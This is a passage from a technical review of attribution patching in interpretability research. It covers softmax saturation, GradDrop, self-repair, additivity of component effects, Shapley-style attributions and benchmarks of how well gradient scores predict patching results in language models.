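Their direct comparison with AtP* is also inconclusive. On head outputs in Pythia-410M, they report errors of 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for their own correction. But they had to write their own version of AtP*, which they describe as linearising the softmax's backward pass, whereas Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly. In any case, the query and key correction isn't meant for head outputs.

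The two approaches complement each other. Recomputing the softmax takes little compute and is exact for the first operation after a query or key. The second-order correction can capture curvature anywhere later in the network, but one step of it can't account for a fully saturated softmax.

### Redistributed attention and GIM

A softmax can also hide a token's importance by redistributing attention. Suppose a head's attention scores before the softmax are 10, 10 and 0 for three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. The head attends equally to the first two tokens and almost not at all to the third, so its output is almost exactly 1. If a patch lowers the first score to 0, the attention moves to the second token and the output stays close to 1. If it lowers both scores to 0, the head attends equally to all three tokens and the output falls to 2/3.

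The gradient for each of the two tokens is close to zero. This correctly predicts the effect of patching either one alone, but it doesn't show that the head needs at least one of them. Zhang and Wang describe GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues that changes the softmax's backward pass to remove the term responsible for this kind of compensation. Both tokens can then receive a substantial score.

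That can be useful for finding circuits. A faithfulness test patches everything outside the circuit at once, so leaving both tokens out of the circuit would cause damage that neither score predicts. But it makes the scores less accurate as estimates of the effect of patching one node alone, because the compensation does happen in that experiment.

Zhang and Wang's results mostly fit this explanation. On the five heads with the largest effects, GIM had a larger error than attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on the John and Mary prompts, the error rose from 18% with attribution patching to 55% with GIM. But in a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, which didn't focus on the top five heads, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM may therefore improve the estimates for typical heads while exaggerating the effects of the most important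 ones.

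## Cancellation between direct and indirect effects

A score can also be far too small because two large effects of opposite sign nearly cancel. For example, if patching a node raises the metric by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 through the change it causes in a later layer, the total effect is +1.

The estimate of the direct effect is usually good because the node's output travels along the residual stream unchanged, so only the final normaliser and the metric can make the response nonlinear. The indirect effect also depends on softmaxes and activation functions, where the gradient is less reliable. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate is −9.99 and the score is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, which is a hundred times too small.

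An ordinary gradient sums the slopes along all paths, so each node gets a single score that already combines its direct and indirect effects. Taking the absolute value of that score doesn't undo any cancellation between them. When scores cancel across positions or examples, the separate scores are still available, so a researcher can add their magnitudes instead.

Let $D$ be the true direct effect, $I$ the true indirect effect and $T = D + I$ the total. If the gradient gets $D$ right but multiplies $I$ by $1 + \varepsilon$, then

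$$\frac{\text{estimate}}{T} = 1 - \varepsilon\,(r - 1), \qquad r = \frac{D}{T}.$$

In the example, the direct-effect ratio $r$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.11, which gives 0.01. If $r$ were 0.77, the same error would change the score by less than 3%. Kramár and colleagues use the magnitude of $r$ to look for cancellation. A ratio above 1 means the indirect effect opposes the direct one.

### GradDrop

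Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, is the second part of AtP*, alongside the softmax correction described in the previous section. It interrupts the indirect routes one layer at a time:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Run a backward pass in which the gradient at the output of layer $\ell$ is zero at every position. The gradient can still flow past the layer along the residual stream, but not through it.
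3. Multiply the resulting gradients by the differences in activation. Each score now estimates the effect of patching a node while holding layer $\ell$'s output at its original value.
4. Repeat this for all $L$ layers, take the absolute value of every estimate, average them, and multiply by $L/(L-1)$.

For one prompt pair, the result is

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left| \hat{I}_{\ell}(n) \right| ,$$

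where $\hat{I}_{\ell}(n)$ is node $n$'s score with layer $\ell$ blocked. The rescaling is necessary because blocking the node's own layer sets its score to zero, so only $L - 1$ of the estimates include the direct effect.

Suppose the example node is in layer 3 of a 12-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 8.

| Blocked layer | Estimated effect of the node |
|---|---|
| Layer 3 (the node's own) | 0 |
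| Layer 8 (the opposing layer) | 10 |
| Each of the other ten layers | 0.01 |

The estimates sum to 10.1, and dividing by 11 gives 0.92. This is 92 times the node's plain score, so a researcher is much more likely to test the node with exact patching.

GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes but no extra forward passes. Each backward pass matches the ordinary one until it reaches the blocked layer, so reusing the shared part reduces the total compute to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ passes. For a 48-layer model, that is 24.5 passes instead of 48. This is far less compute than patching every node, but much more than the single backward pass of ordinary attribution patching.

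Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B with the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. It greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that ordinary attribution patching had most seriously underrated. Their direct-effect ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes that have a direct effect. (Over all nodes the median is 0, because most have none.)

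The first two ratios are good evidence of cancellation. If the total effect had the same sign as the direct one, later layers cancelled 81% and 92% of the neurons' direct effects. By the formula above, overestimating the indirect effect by 23% or 9% would then reduce the score to zero. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between two indirect routes. GradDrop can correct that too, since blocking a layer on one route leaves the other intact, but the ratio provides no evidence that this happened.

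GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation depends heavily on the prompt pair. The indirect effect may offset the direct effect almost exactly on one pair but only by half on the next, so the average of the absolute scores is well above zero even without GradDrop. They tested this on 120 variants of the John and Mary prompts and on 100 pairs in which the model must choose between "a" and "an". They recommend the full AtP* for single prompt pairs, but for larger sets of prompts they recommend only the softmax correction for attention nodes and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

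### Self-repair

Strong cancellation is unlikely to be rare, because there is a lot of evidence that later layers often oppose earlier ones. Most of this evidence comes from research on self-repair, in which later components compensate when a researcher alters an earlier one.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last position with its output on 15 other prompts. The layer's total effect is the resulting change in the logit of the model's top answer. They calculated the direct effect by applying the model's output matrix to the layer's output, with the final normaliser frozen.

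One would expect removing a layer to do at least as much damage as its direct effect, since later layers also lose an input. In fact, the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers, and the two were only weakly correlated. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed after each replacement. They found two kinds of compensation:

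- Another attention layer sometimes contributed more. When they replaced attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 made up for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads.
- Late MLP layers normally lowered the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later response, and almost all of that response came from MLPs. This model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, so the earlier hypothesis that models learn to compensate because of dropout can't be the whole explanation.

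Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, checked whether the effect also occurs for single attention heads on ordinary text. For several model families, they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, using up to a million tokens from a training dataset. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} ,$$

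where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers had substantial self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effects were largest. But the self-repair was usually incomplete and varied enormously between tokens. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so replacing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

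Part of the repair came from the final normaliser. Removing a head often shortens the residual-stream vector, so the normaliser divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this amplification makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. Another part came from small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of tokens. This variation could help explain why the benefit of GradDrop also depends on the prompt.

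### Standing opposition and backups

Whether self-repair affects a gradient depends on what the later component does before the researcher intervenes. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one reads it and adds $-0.7x$. Zeroing the early component also removes the later one's contribution, so the total effect is $0.3x$. The gradient includes the later component's slope of $-0.7$, so the gradient-times-activation score is also $0.3x$.

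If the backup instead stays inactive until the first component is nearly gone, its slope is zero on the original prompt, so the first component's score would be the full $x$ even if the backup made up for most of the loss. GradDrop wouldn't change this, because no gradient flows through the backup. Exact patching of the top-ranked nodes would expose the overestimate.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is standing opposition, meaning that later directions already oppose the signal before it is removed. They studied four language models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons step by step from their values on a true statement to their values on a matching false one, and the reverse, and measured how much each of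 81 later directions contributed to the verdict at each step. The contributions followed roughly straight lines, whereas the contribution of a direction that became active only after the signal was lost would stay flat and then rise. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and 52 of these opposed the original neurons. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at intermediate steps with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

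On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were opponents. If the response is linear over the whole range of the patch, the gradient on the original prompt already includes that response. The share of opponents may not be typical, because the main experiments used a single task and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The normaliser explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. One likely reason is that swapping in a value from a matched prompt changes the length of the residual-stream vector less than removing a head does.

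Layers also often oppose each other when nobody alters the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with cosine similarity averaging about −0.2 and falling as low as −0.4. Doubling one layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. For many of the main directions in a layer's output, the next layer responded with a slope close to −1, so it removed about as much as the first layer had added. A node that writes in such a direction has a gradient of roughly 1 − 1 = 0 after one layer, even if its direct effect is large. The paper measured opposition between vectors, so its results don't show how often effects on a particular metric cancel.

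Both kinds of compensation can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text from Pythia-410M, the heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so, while backup heads contributed more. Removing the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of the backup heads did not produce the backup response. The response must therefore depend on other routes, and a score for the direct edge between a retrieval head and a backup head could miss it.

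(The term has a second meaning. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which introduced GIM, uses "attention self-repair" for the redistribution of attention within one softmax, as described in the previous section.)

### Is a small total effect the right answer?

Attribution patching estimates how much the metric changes when a node is patched. If that change is 1, a method that scores the node at 10 because of its direct effect mispredicts the result of the patch. Kramár and colleagues largely accept this. They judge GradDrop by how well it finds nodes with large total effects, and they see little need to approximate direct effects.

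But a node with a small total effect can still have a large direct effect. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produces it in the intact model or the ones that would compensate for its loss. In the example, if later fine-tuning stops the opposing layer from responding, the node's total effect rises from 1 to 10, a change that can't be predicted from a list of total effects.

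Rushing and Nanda think the problem is less serious for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and an important head can lose much of its measured effect and still be found. They see more risk for borderline components and for those whose loss the model fully compensates for, so it makes sense to report the direct effect alongside the total effect. This doesn't help with nodes at earlier positions, which have no direct effect on the prediction, but a researcher can patch such a node while holding a later layer fixed.

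### What GradDrop estimates

GradDrop averages the absolute values of several estimates, each of which approximates the effect of patching the node with one layer's output held fixed. The resulting score has no sign and is neither the total effect nor the direct effect.

In the 12-layer example, GradDrop's 0.92 happens to be close to the true total of 1. With the same effects in a 48-layer model, the score would be 0.22. If the indirect effect had to pass through two layers in sequence, blocking either one would reveal the full 10, and the score in the 12-layer model would be 1.83. The score therefore depends on the number of layers and the length of the routes as well as the size of the effects.

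GradDrop also can't distinguish an estimate that cancels by mistake from an effect that actually cancels. Suppose a second node has a direct effect of 10 and a true indirect effect of −9.99. Its total effect is 0.01, and the plain score is correct, but GradDrop gives it 0.92, the same as the first node. Exact patching gives 1 for the first node and 0.01 for the second. GradDrop is therefore useful for choosing which nodes to test, but not for reporting how large their effects are.

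Zhang and Wang's second-order correction is meant to estimate the total effect. In the first example, it would have to add 0.99 to an estimate of 0.01. If the error is mostly second-order, the reliability score would be about 99, far above the threshold of 0.3. Zhang and Wang didn't test the correction specifically on cancelled nodes.

The separate GradDrop estimates are more informative about the mechanism than their average, and the method has already computed them. In the example, the node's score rises from 0.01 to 10 when the researcher blocks layer 8, so layer 8 is the one opposing the node.

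## Whether the effects of separate components add up

The corrections for saturation and cancellation help predict what happens when a researcher patches one node. A circuit consists of many nodes, and most methods get from one to many by adding scores. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the metric from patching node $i$ alone, and $\Delta_C$ the change from patching every node in a set $C$ together. The additivity assumption is

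$$\Delta_C = \sum_{i \in C} \Delta_i .$$

The effects of separate components may not add up to their joint effect, even if each one is measured exactly. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) measured the effect of switching off each of the 22,720 filters in an image classifier, then switched off random sets containing 5% of the filters. The sums of the individual effects correlated at only 0.34 with the joint effects.

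### Redundancy and dependence

Suppose the metric is either the larger of two activations, $\max(a, b)$, or their product, $ab$. Both activations are 1, and the researcher sets them to zero.

| Change in the metric | max(a, b) | ab |
|---|---|---|
| Removing only a | 0 | −1 |
| Removing only b | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of the two | 0 | −2 |
| Removing both | −1 | −1 |

When the metric is the maximum of two activations, either one is enough on its own, so the sum of their separate effects misses the entire joint effect. The sum counts the same loss twice when the metric is their product, because both activations are necessary.

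The maximum has a kink at $a = b$, so its gradient there depends on convention. Software may give one input a slope of 1 and the other 0, or give each a slope of ½. The estimated effects are then −1 and 0, or −½ and −½. Neither pair gives the correct individual effects, but both add up to the correct joint effect. The same can happen when the inputs differ. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, the gradient estimates are −1 and 0, the true individual effects are −0.1 and 0, and the joint effect is −1. Using the true individual effects would make the joint prediction less accurate, because they add up to only −0.1.

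Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three heads that normally write the correct name. This changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that the effects of heads that help detect the repeated name and later heads that use this information depend on each other. In all 36 pairs, patching one head reduced the other's effect.

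They also found a group of heads whose effect changes sign. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Patching the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched, so no single score for these heads could predict both results.

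Additivity sometimes holds almost exactly. *Accordion* (2026) tests it in a language model that runs some of its layers twice, by removing what three of those layers add to the residual stream on the second pass. When the three layers were spaced apart, removing their contributions together raised the model's loss by 96% to 103% of the sum of the separate increases. For adjacent layers the figure was 15% to 33%, presumably because they depend more on each other's output. Removing everything the layers add on the second pass raised the loss by about a quarter of the sum of the separate increases, so additivity for a few spaced layers doesn't extend to the whole model.

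### Cross terms between components

A Taylor expansion shows what the sum leaves out. If no patched node feeds into another, the second-order estimate is

$$\Delta_C \approx \sum_i \left[ \nabla_i M \cdot \delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\, \delta_i \right] + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j ,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to node $i$. The bracket is the second-order estimate for a single component. The last sum contains the cross terms, in which $H_{ij}$ measures how a change to node $j$ alters the slope at node $i$. For the product, both slopes are 1, both changes are −1, and the mixed derivative is 1. The estimate is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, as it should be.

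If one patched node does feed into another, their effects can overlap without any curvature, as they do in the 1-2-3 network.

Second-order terms aren't always enough. For a product of three activations, all equal to 1, the individual effects sum to −3 and the three cross terms add 3, which gives 0. The true joint effect is −1, and the difference is a three-way interaction. An exact formula needs a term for every subset of two or more components:

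$$\Delta_C = \sum_{i \in C} \Delta_i + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \geq 2}} I_T , \qquad I_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |R|}\, \Delta_R .$$

For 20 heads, the second sum has more than a million terms. For the maximum, the second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the tie, so the cross term is usually zero even though the components are redundant.

Interactions tend to be smaller when the two prompts are similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it is at most the product of the size of the component's change, the size of the bypass's change, and the largest curvature between them. This interaction also equals the difference between a head's effect when researchers patch from the second prompt into the original and its effect when they patch in the other direction. In GPT-2 small, heads ranked similarly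 in both directions when the second prompt only swapped the names (a correlation of 0.92), but much less so when it used three different names (0.51).

Computing every cross term is impractical for small components such as neurons. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, but the 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the Chinchilla example form about $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs. Zhang and Wang estimate that the number of Hessian-vector products, each of which takes an extra backward pass, grows with the square of the number of components. In principle, one product per component is enough, because it gives that component's cross terms with all the others. The total for one chosen set takes a single product, so checking a specific circuit is practical.

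As Zhang and Wang point out, cross terms change the total for a circuit but not the ranking of single components. If only node $i$ changes, every other $\delta_j$ is zero and the cross terms vanish. The ranking can still be a poor guide to which components belong in a circuit, since redundant components may all rank low. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on these quantities can distinguish the two.

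One way to find backup heads is to measure each head's effect twice, with a chosen set of heads present and with it removed, and rank heads by the increase. This method ranked one of the eight backup heads above another head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 for AtP* with GradDrop on the unaltered model. Comparing AtP* scores between the two states did almost as well as comparing exact ablation effects, so the main problem was scoring only the unaltered model, not the use of gradients. But the researcher has to know which heads to remove first. When the method removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the probability fell to 0.40, which is worse than chance.

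Without such a starting set, a researcher can search for interactions by removing random combinations. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a pattern they found in two tasks, where large interactions among many inputs usually came with large interactions among subsets of those inputs. They fit decision trees to the results of random removals and extract the interactions from the trees. In Llama-3.1-8B, they could prune more attention heads with this method than with an additive model.

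### Patching random sets

Kramár and colleagues also use random sets, but to estimate individual effects. In their subsampling method, each run selects every node independently with probability $p$, patches all the selected nodes together, and records the change in the metric. The estimate for node $n$ is

$$\hat{I}(n) = \text{mean effect of sets with } n \;-\; \text{mean effect of sets without } n .$$

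If effects are additive, the other nodes contribute equally to both means on average, so their contributions cancel out. Every run provides information about every node, and each run can use a different prompt pair, so the method suits large datasets.

Interactions bias the estimate. If they occur only between pairs, and $\sigma_{nm}$ is the interaction between nodes $n$ and $m$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{I}(n)] = I(n) + p \sum_{m \neq n} \sigma_{nm} .$$

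The interaction is −1 for the maximum and +1 for the product. With $p = 0.01$, the expected estimates are −0.01 and −0.99, close to the true individual effects of 0 and −1. But a node's bias adds up over its interactions with all other nodes. A node with 1,000 interactions of −0.01 each would have a bias of −0.1 at this $p$.

Kramár and colleagues used values of 0.01 and 0.03 for $p$, after larger values did worse. Even at these values the estimates are noisy, because each run also patches many other nodes. They found attribution patching more efficient for identifying the most important nodes, so subsampling is more useful for checking what that method missed.

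Suppose a researcher has tested the 1,024 nodes that AtP* ranks highest. For each remaining node, let $d$ be the subsampling estimate and $s$ its standard error. To test whether the node's true effect could be as large as some threshold $\theta$, Kramár and colleagues compute

$$t = \frac{\theta - |d|}{s} .$$

A large $t$ makes an effect of that size implausible. The researcher then finds the smallest $\theta$ they can rule out for every remaining node at the chosen confidence level. With many runs, the 99% bound is roughly the largest value of $|d| + 2.33s$ for any remaining node. If the node with the largest value has an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the researcher can be 99% confident that AtP* missed no effect larger than about 0.043. More runs reduce $s$ and tighten the bound.

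The confidence level depends on approximate additivity and roughly normal errors. If interactions offset a node's effect, the bound can be too low. The bound also applies only to individual nodes. If the metric behaves like the maximum of two redundant nodes, both would have estimates near zero, even though removing both would reduce the metric to zero.

The same bias can help when predicting joint effects. Shah and colleagues used linear regression to fit an additive model to 100,000 random ablations of their image classifier. Each filter's score reflects its average effect when about 5% of the other filters are also missing. The sums of these scores had a correlation of 0.65 with new joint effects, compared with 0.34 for sums of the exact individual effects. Additive scores can therefore be useful for sets of components if researchers estimate them under conditions similar to the ones they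 want to predict.

### Dividing a joint effect

Another approach divides the joint effect among the components. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution, over all possible orders, when the components are added to the reference one at a time. For the maximum, the first activation added raises the metric from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. For the product, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each activation comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½ in both examples.

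Averaging the expected subsampling estimate over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the negative of the Shapley value, because subsampling measures the effect of removal. But exact Shapley values take far too long to compute for most models. According to *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022), $d$ components require $d\,2^{d-1}$ separate increments, or about $10^{45}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

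Integrated gradients require less computation than Shapley values and equal them for products of distinct inputs and sums of such products, but the two can differ greatly for other functions. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ with equal inputs and a reference of zero, *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that Shapley values give each input half, while integrated gradients give $x_1$ a share of 100/101. For the maximum of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, integrated gradients give everything to $a$, while the Shapley values are 0.55 for $a$ and 0.45 for $b$. When $a = b$, integrated gradients depend on the same convention for ties as the ordinary gradient.

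Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians to give pairs their own scores. The method applies integrated gradients to the integrated-gradients score of each input. For two different inputs,

$$\Gamma_{ij} = u_i\, u_j \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 f_{ij}(x' + \alpha\beta\, u)\; \alpha\beta \; d\alpha\, d\beta ,$$

where $u = x - x'$ is the difference between the input and the reference, and $f_{ij}$ is the mixed second derivative of the output. The self term $\Gamma_{ii}$ is the input's integrated-gradients score minus its interactions with all other inputs, so the full table sums to the change in the output. For the product, all four entries are ¼. The pair gets ½ (the sum of $\Gamma_{ab}$ and $\Gamma_{ba}$), and each activation gets ¼ by itself. Janizek and colleagues interpret the self term as a main effect, but neither activation has any effect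 on the product while the other is zero.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes another method, the Shapley–Taylor index, as an approximation of Integrated Hessians, but the two methods give different results for the product. For two components, Shapley–Taylor assigns each one the effect of adding it alone to the reference, and assigns the rest to the pair.

| Method | max(1, 1) | 1 × 1 |
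|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½, or 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Integrated Hessians | Depends on smoothing | ¼ and ¼, pair ½ |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 and 1, pair −1 | 0 and 0, pair 1 |

Integrated Hessians need smoothing because ReLU networks, like the maximum, have zero second derivatives almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve and set its sharpness with a parameter. At the exact tie, the result depends heavily on that parameter. With a sharpness of 10, the pair gets −1.25 and each activation gets 1.125; with 100, the pair gets −12.5 and each activation gets 6.75. Exact ties are rare in practice, and the method identified interactions well in simulations that included maxima of random inputs.

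Any division of the total among individual components loses information. Removing two components separately and together gives three effects, but dividing the total gives only two scores. For two activations that both equal 1, the Shapley values are ½ and ½ whether the metric is their maximum or their product, although removing one activation leaves the maximum unchanged and reduces the product to zero. Adding an exact pair term recovers the lost information for two components. With $n$ components there are $2^n - 1$ possible sets to remove, and scores for individuals and pairs can't determine all of their effects if three or more components interact.

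## How well the scores predict the results of interventions

Researchers check attribution scores against interventions in four ways, which are easy to confuse:

- Effect sizes: does a score equal the change in the metric when the researcher patches that node or edge?
- Ranking: do the highest-scoring nodes have the largest effects?
- Circuit recovery: do the highest-scoring parts match a circuit already known from other evidence?
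- Faithfulness: does the model keep its behaviour when the researcher patches everything except the highest-scoring parts?

A method can pass one test and fail another. If three nodes have effects of 6, 4 and 1 and scores of 3, 2 and 0.5, the scores rank the nodes perfectly, but each is half the true effect. Two redundant nodes can each correctly score zero because removing either one alone has no effect, yet a circuit that leaves out both may fail completely.

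A test can reveal an error in a summed score only if it intervenes on everything included in the sum. For example, patching one head at one position can't show whether it makes sense to add the head's scores across positions, and patching one layer at a time can't reveal double counting between layers.

### Effect sizes

Syed and colleagues compared edge scores with exact activation patching on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The fit was poor, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that the scores overestimate effects by about a factor of two.

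The slope is weak evidence that every score is double the true effect. In ordinary least squares, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the true effects' standard deviation to the estimates'. Dividing the slope by the correlation (0.531/0.52) gives a ratio of about 1, so the true effects vary about as much as the estimates do. Most of the mismatch is therefore scatter, which halving every score wouldn't fix. But for the few edges with the highest scores, the metric's initial slope did overestimate the effect, because the metric flattened out as Syed and colleagues gradually moved these edges towards their second-prompt values.

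Each edge in this comparison covers all token positions, and so does the patch. Errors from adding scores across positions would contribute to the scatter, but the comparison can't distinguish them from errors caused by saturation at a single position.

Normalisers are a plausible cause of the poor fit. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing every LayerNorm from GPT-2. They replaced the divisor in one LayerNorm at a time with a fixed number and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. For GPT-2 XL, the loss on filtered text rose by about 0.03.

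Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small made estimates of a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit exact. In the original model, the usual estimate, which holds the final LayerNorm's divisor fixed, was off by 49% of the average effect. Without LayerNorm, direct effects also add up exactly across heads and layers, apart from constant terms, because the direct path to the logits is linear. But attribution patching, which estimates total effects, did not become significantly more accurate.

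So most of its error in GPT-2 probably comes from the remaining nonlinearities (the attention softmaxes and activation functions). This seems somewhat at odds with the large gains from RelP, which freezes normalisers as one of its main changes. But RelP also changes the gradients of activation functions, which may explain the gains. Fine-tuning may also have altered the model in ways that offset the benefit of removing LayerNorm.

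### Correcting scores with a few exact measurements

Another option is to accept that the scores are wrong and measure how wrong they are. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that the errors of many components on one prompt share a sign. A small sample can then correct components that nobody has measured. For the neurons in one layer, the procedure is:

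1. Compute the ordinary score $g_i$ of every neuron.
2. Sort the neurons by absolute score into eight equal groups, draw a pilot sample evenly from the groups, and measure the true effect $\Delta_j$ of each sampled neuron by patching it.
3. Take the median error in the sample and add it to every unmeasured score.
4. Spend the remaining measurements on the neurons with the highest absolute scores, and replace those scores with the true effects.

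The corrected score of an unmeasured neuron is

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = g_i + \operatorname{median}_{j \in \text{pilot}} (\Delta_j - g_j).$$

If the errors in a pilot of four are 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, the median is 0.025. Adding it to a score of 0.100 gives 0.125. Adding the mean instead would raise the score by 0.24 because of the single outlier.

With 256 exact measurements per layer, the correction reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, depending on the task, compared with a method that measures only the highest-scoring neurons in the same running time. The reduction was 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. A pilot of 32 or 64 neurons achieved most of the gain, but the sample has to be representative. Using the median error of the highest-scoring neurons instead gave worse results than no correction in eight of nine settings.

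On Gemma, the whole correction procedure took between 1.3 and 2.1 seconds per layer. Whether it saves time depends on the task. On the John and Mary task, it reduced the error to below 1% of the total effect in 2.1 seconds, while exact measurements alone took 16.4 seconds. On subject-verb agreement, measuring 32 neurons was enough and took 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.25 seconds for the correction. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction improves the estimates of effect size much more than it improves the identification of the largest effects.

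To correct averages over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues estimate each attention head's typical error on calibration prompts and add it to the head's average score on new prompts. On factual questions, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On the John and Mary task, it raised the error by 52% in one of those models, probably because the calibration measurements over-represented prompts on which a head scored highly. Where the correction helped, the analysis had to cover roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saved as much computation as the calibration used.

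Because the errors share a sign, they accumulate when scores are summed over a layer. If each of the 14,336 neurons in a layer has an error of magnitude 0.001, the error in the sum is typically about 0.12 when the signs are random, but 14.3 when they are all the same. Zhang and colleagues patched neurons individually, so their experiments don't show how large this problem is in practice. A researcher could measure it with one forward pass that patches the whole layer.

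### Finding the largest effects

Accurate effect sizes matter less if the scores are only used to choose which nodes to patch. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed their benchmark to measure how much compute the search takes. They rank all nodes by score, run exact patching on them in that order, and count the forward passes needed to reach the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects, including the compute used to calculate the scores.

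Suppose the three most important nodes rank 1st, 4th and 50th by estimated score. Finding the top one, two and three nodes then takes 1, 4 and 50 patches, compared with 1, 2 and 3 for a perfect ranking. Kramár and colleagues summarise these ratios (1, 2 and 16.7) with a weighted geometric mean, in which the ratio for the top $K$ nodes has weight $1/K$. The result here is about 2, ignoring the compute needed for the scores. One badly ranked node therefore has a fairly small effect on the summary, so they recommend also looking at the full curves of compute against $K$.

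The benchmark covers Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It tests MLP neurons and, separately, each head's queries, keys, values and outputs. Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than patching nodes in random order, patching random subsets, or patching blocks of nodes and then searching inside the important blocks. AtP* did even better when the goal was to find every top node. When the goal was to find only 90% of them, attribution patching's worst mistakes mattered much less, because they involve a small minority of nodes.

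Most of the tests used a single pair of closely matched prompts, which might favour a linear estimate. But the scores were only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of ordinary text. They also worked well on sets of prompt pairs, where measuring the true effect of one node takes a separate pass for every pair.

This benchmark treats each component at each position as a separate node, so its results provide no evidence about sums over positions or layers. It can detect one kind of aggregation error. The estimate averages absolute scores over prompts, so a node whose effects cancel between prompts can rank too high, and patching it adds to the measured compute.

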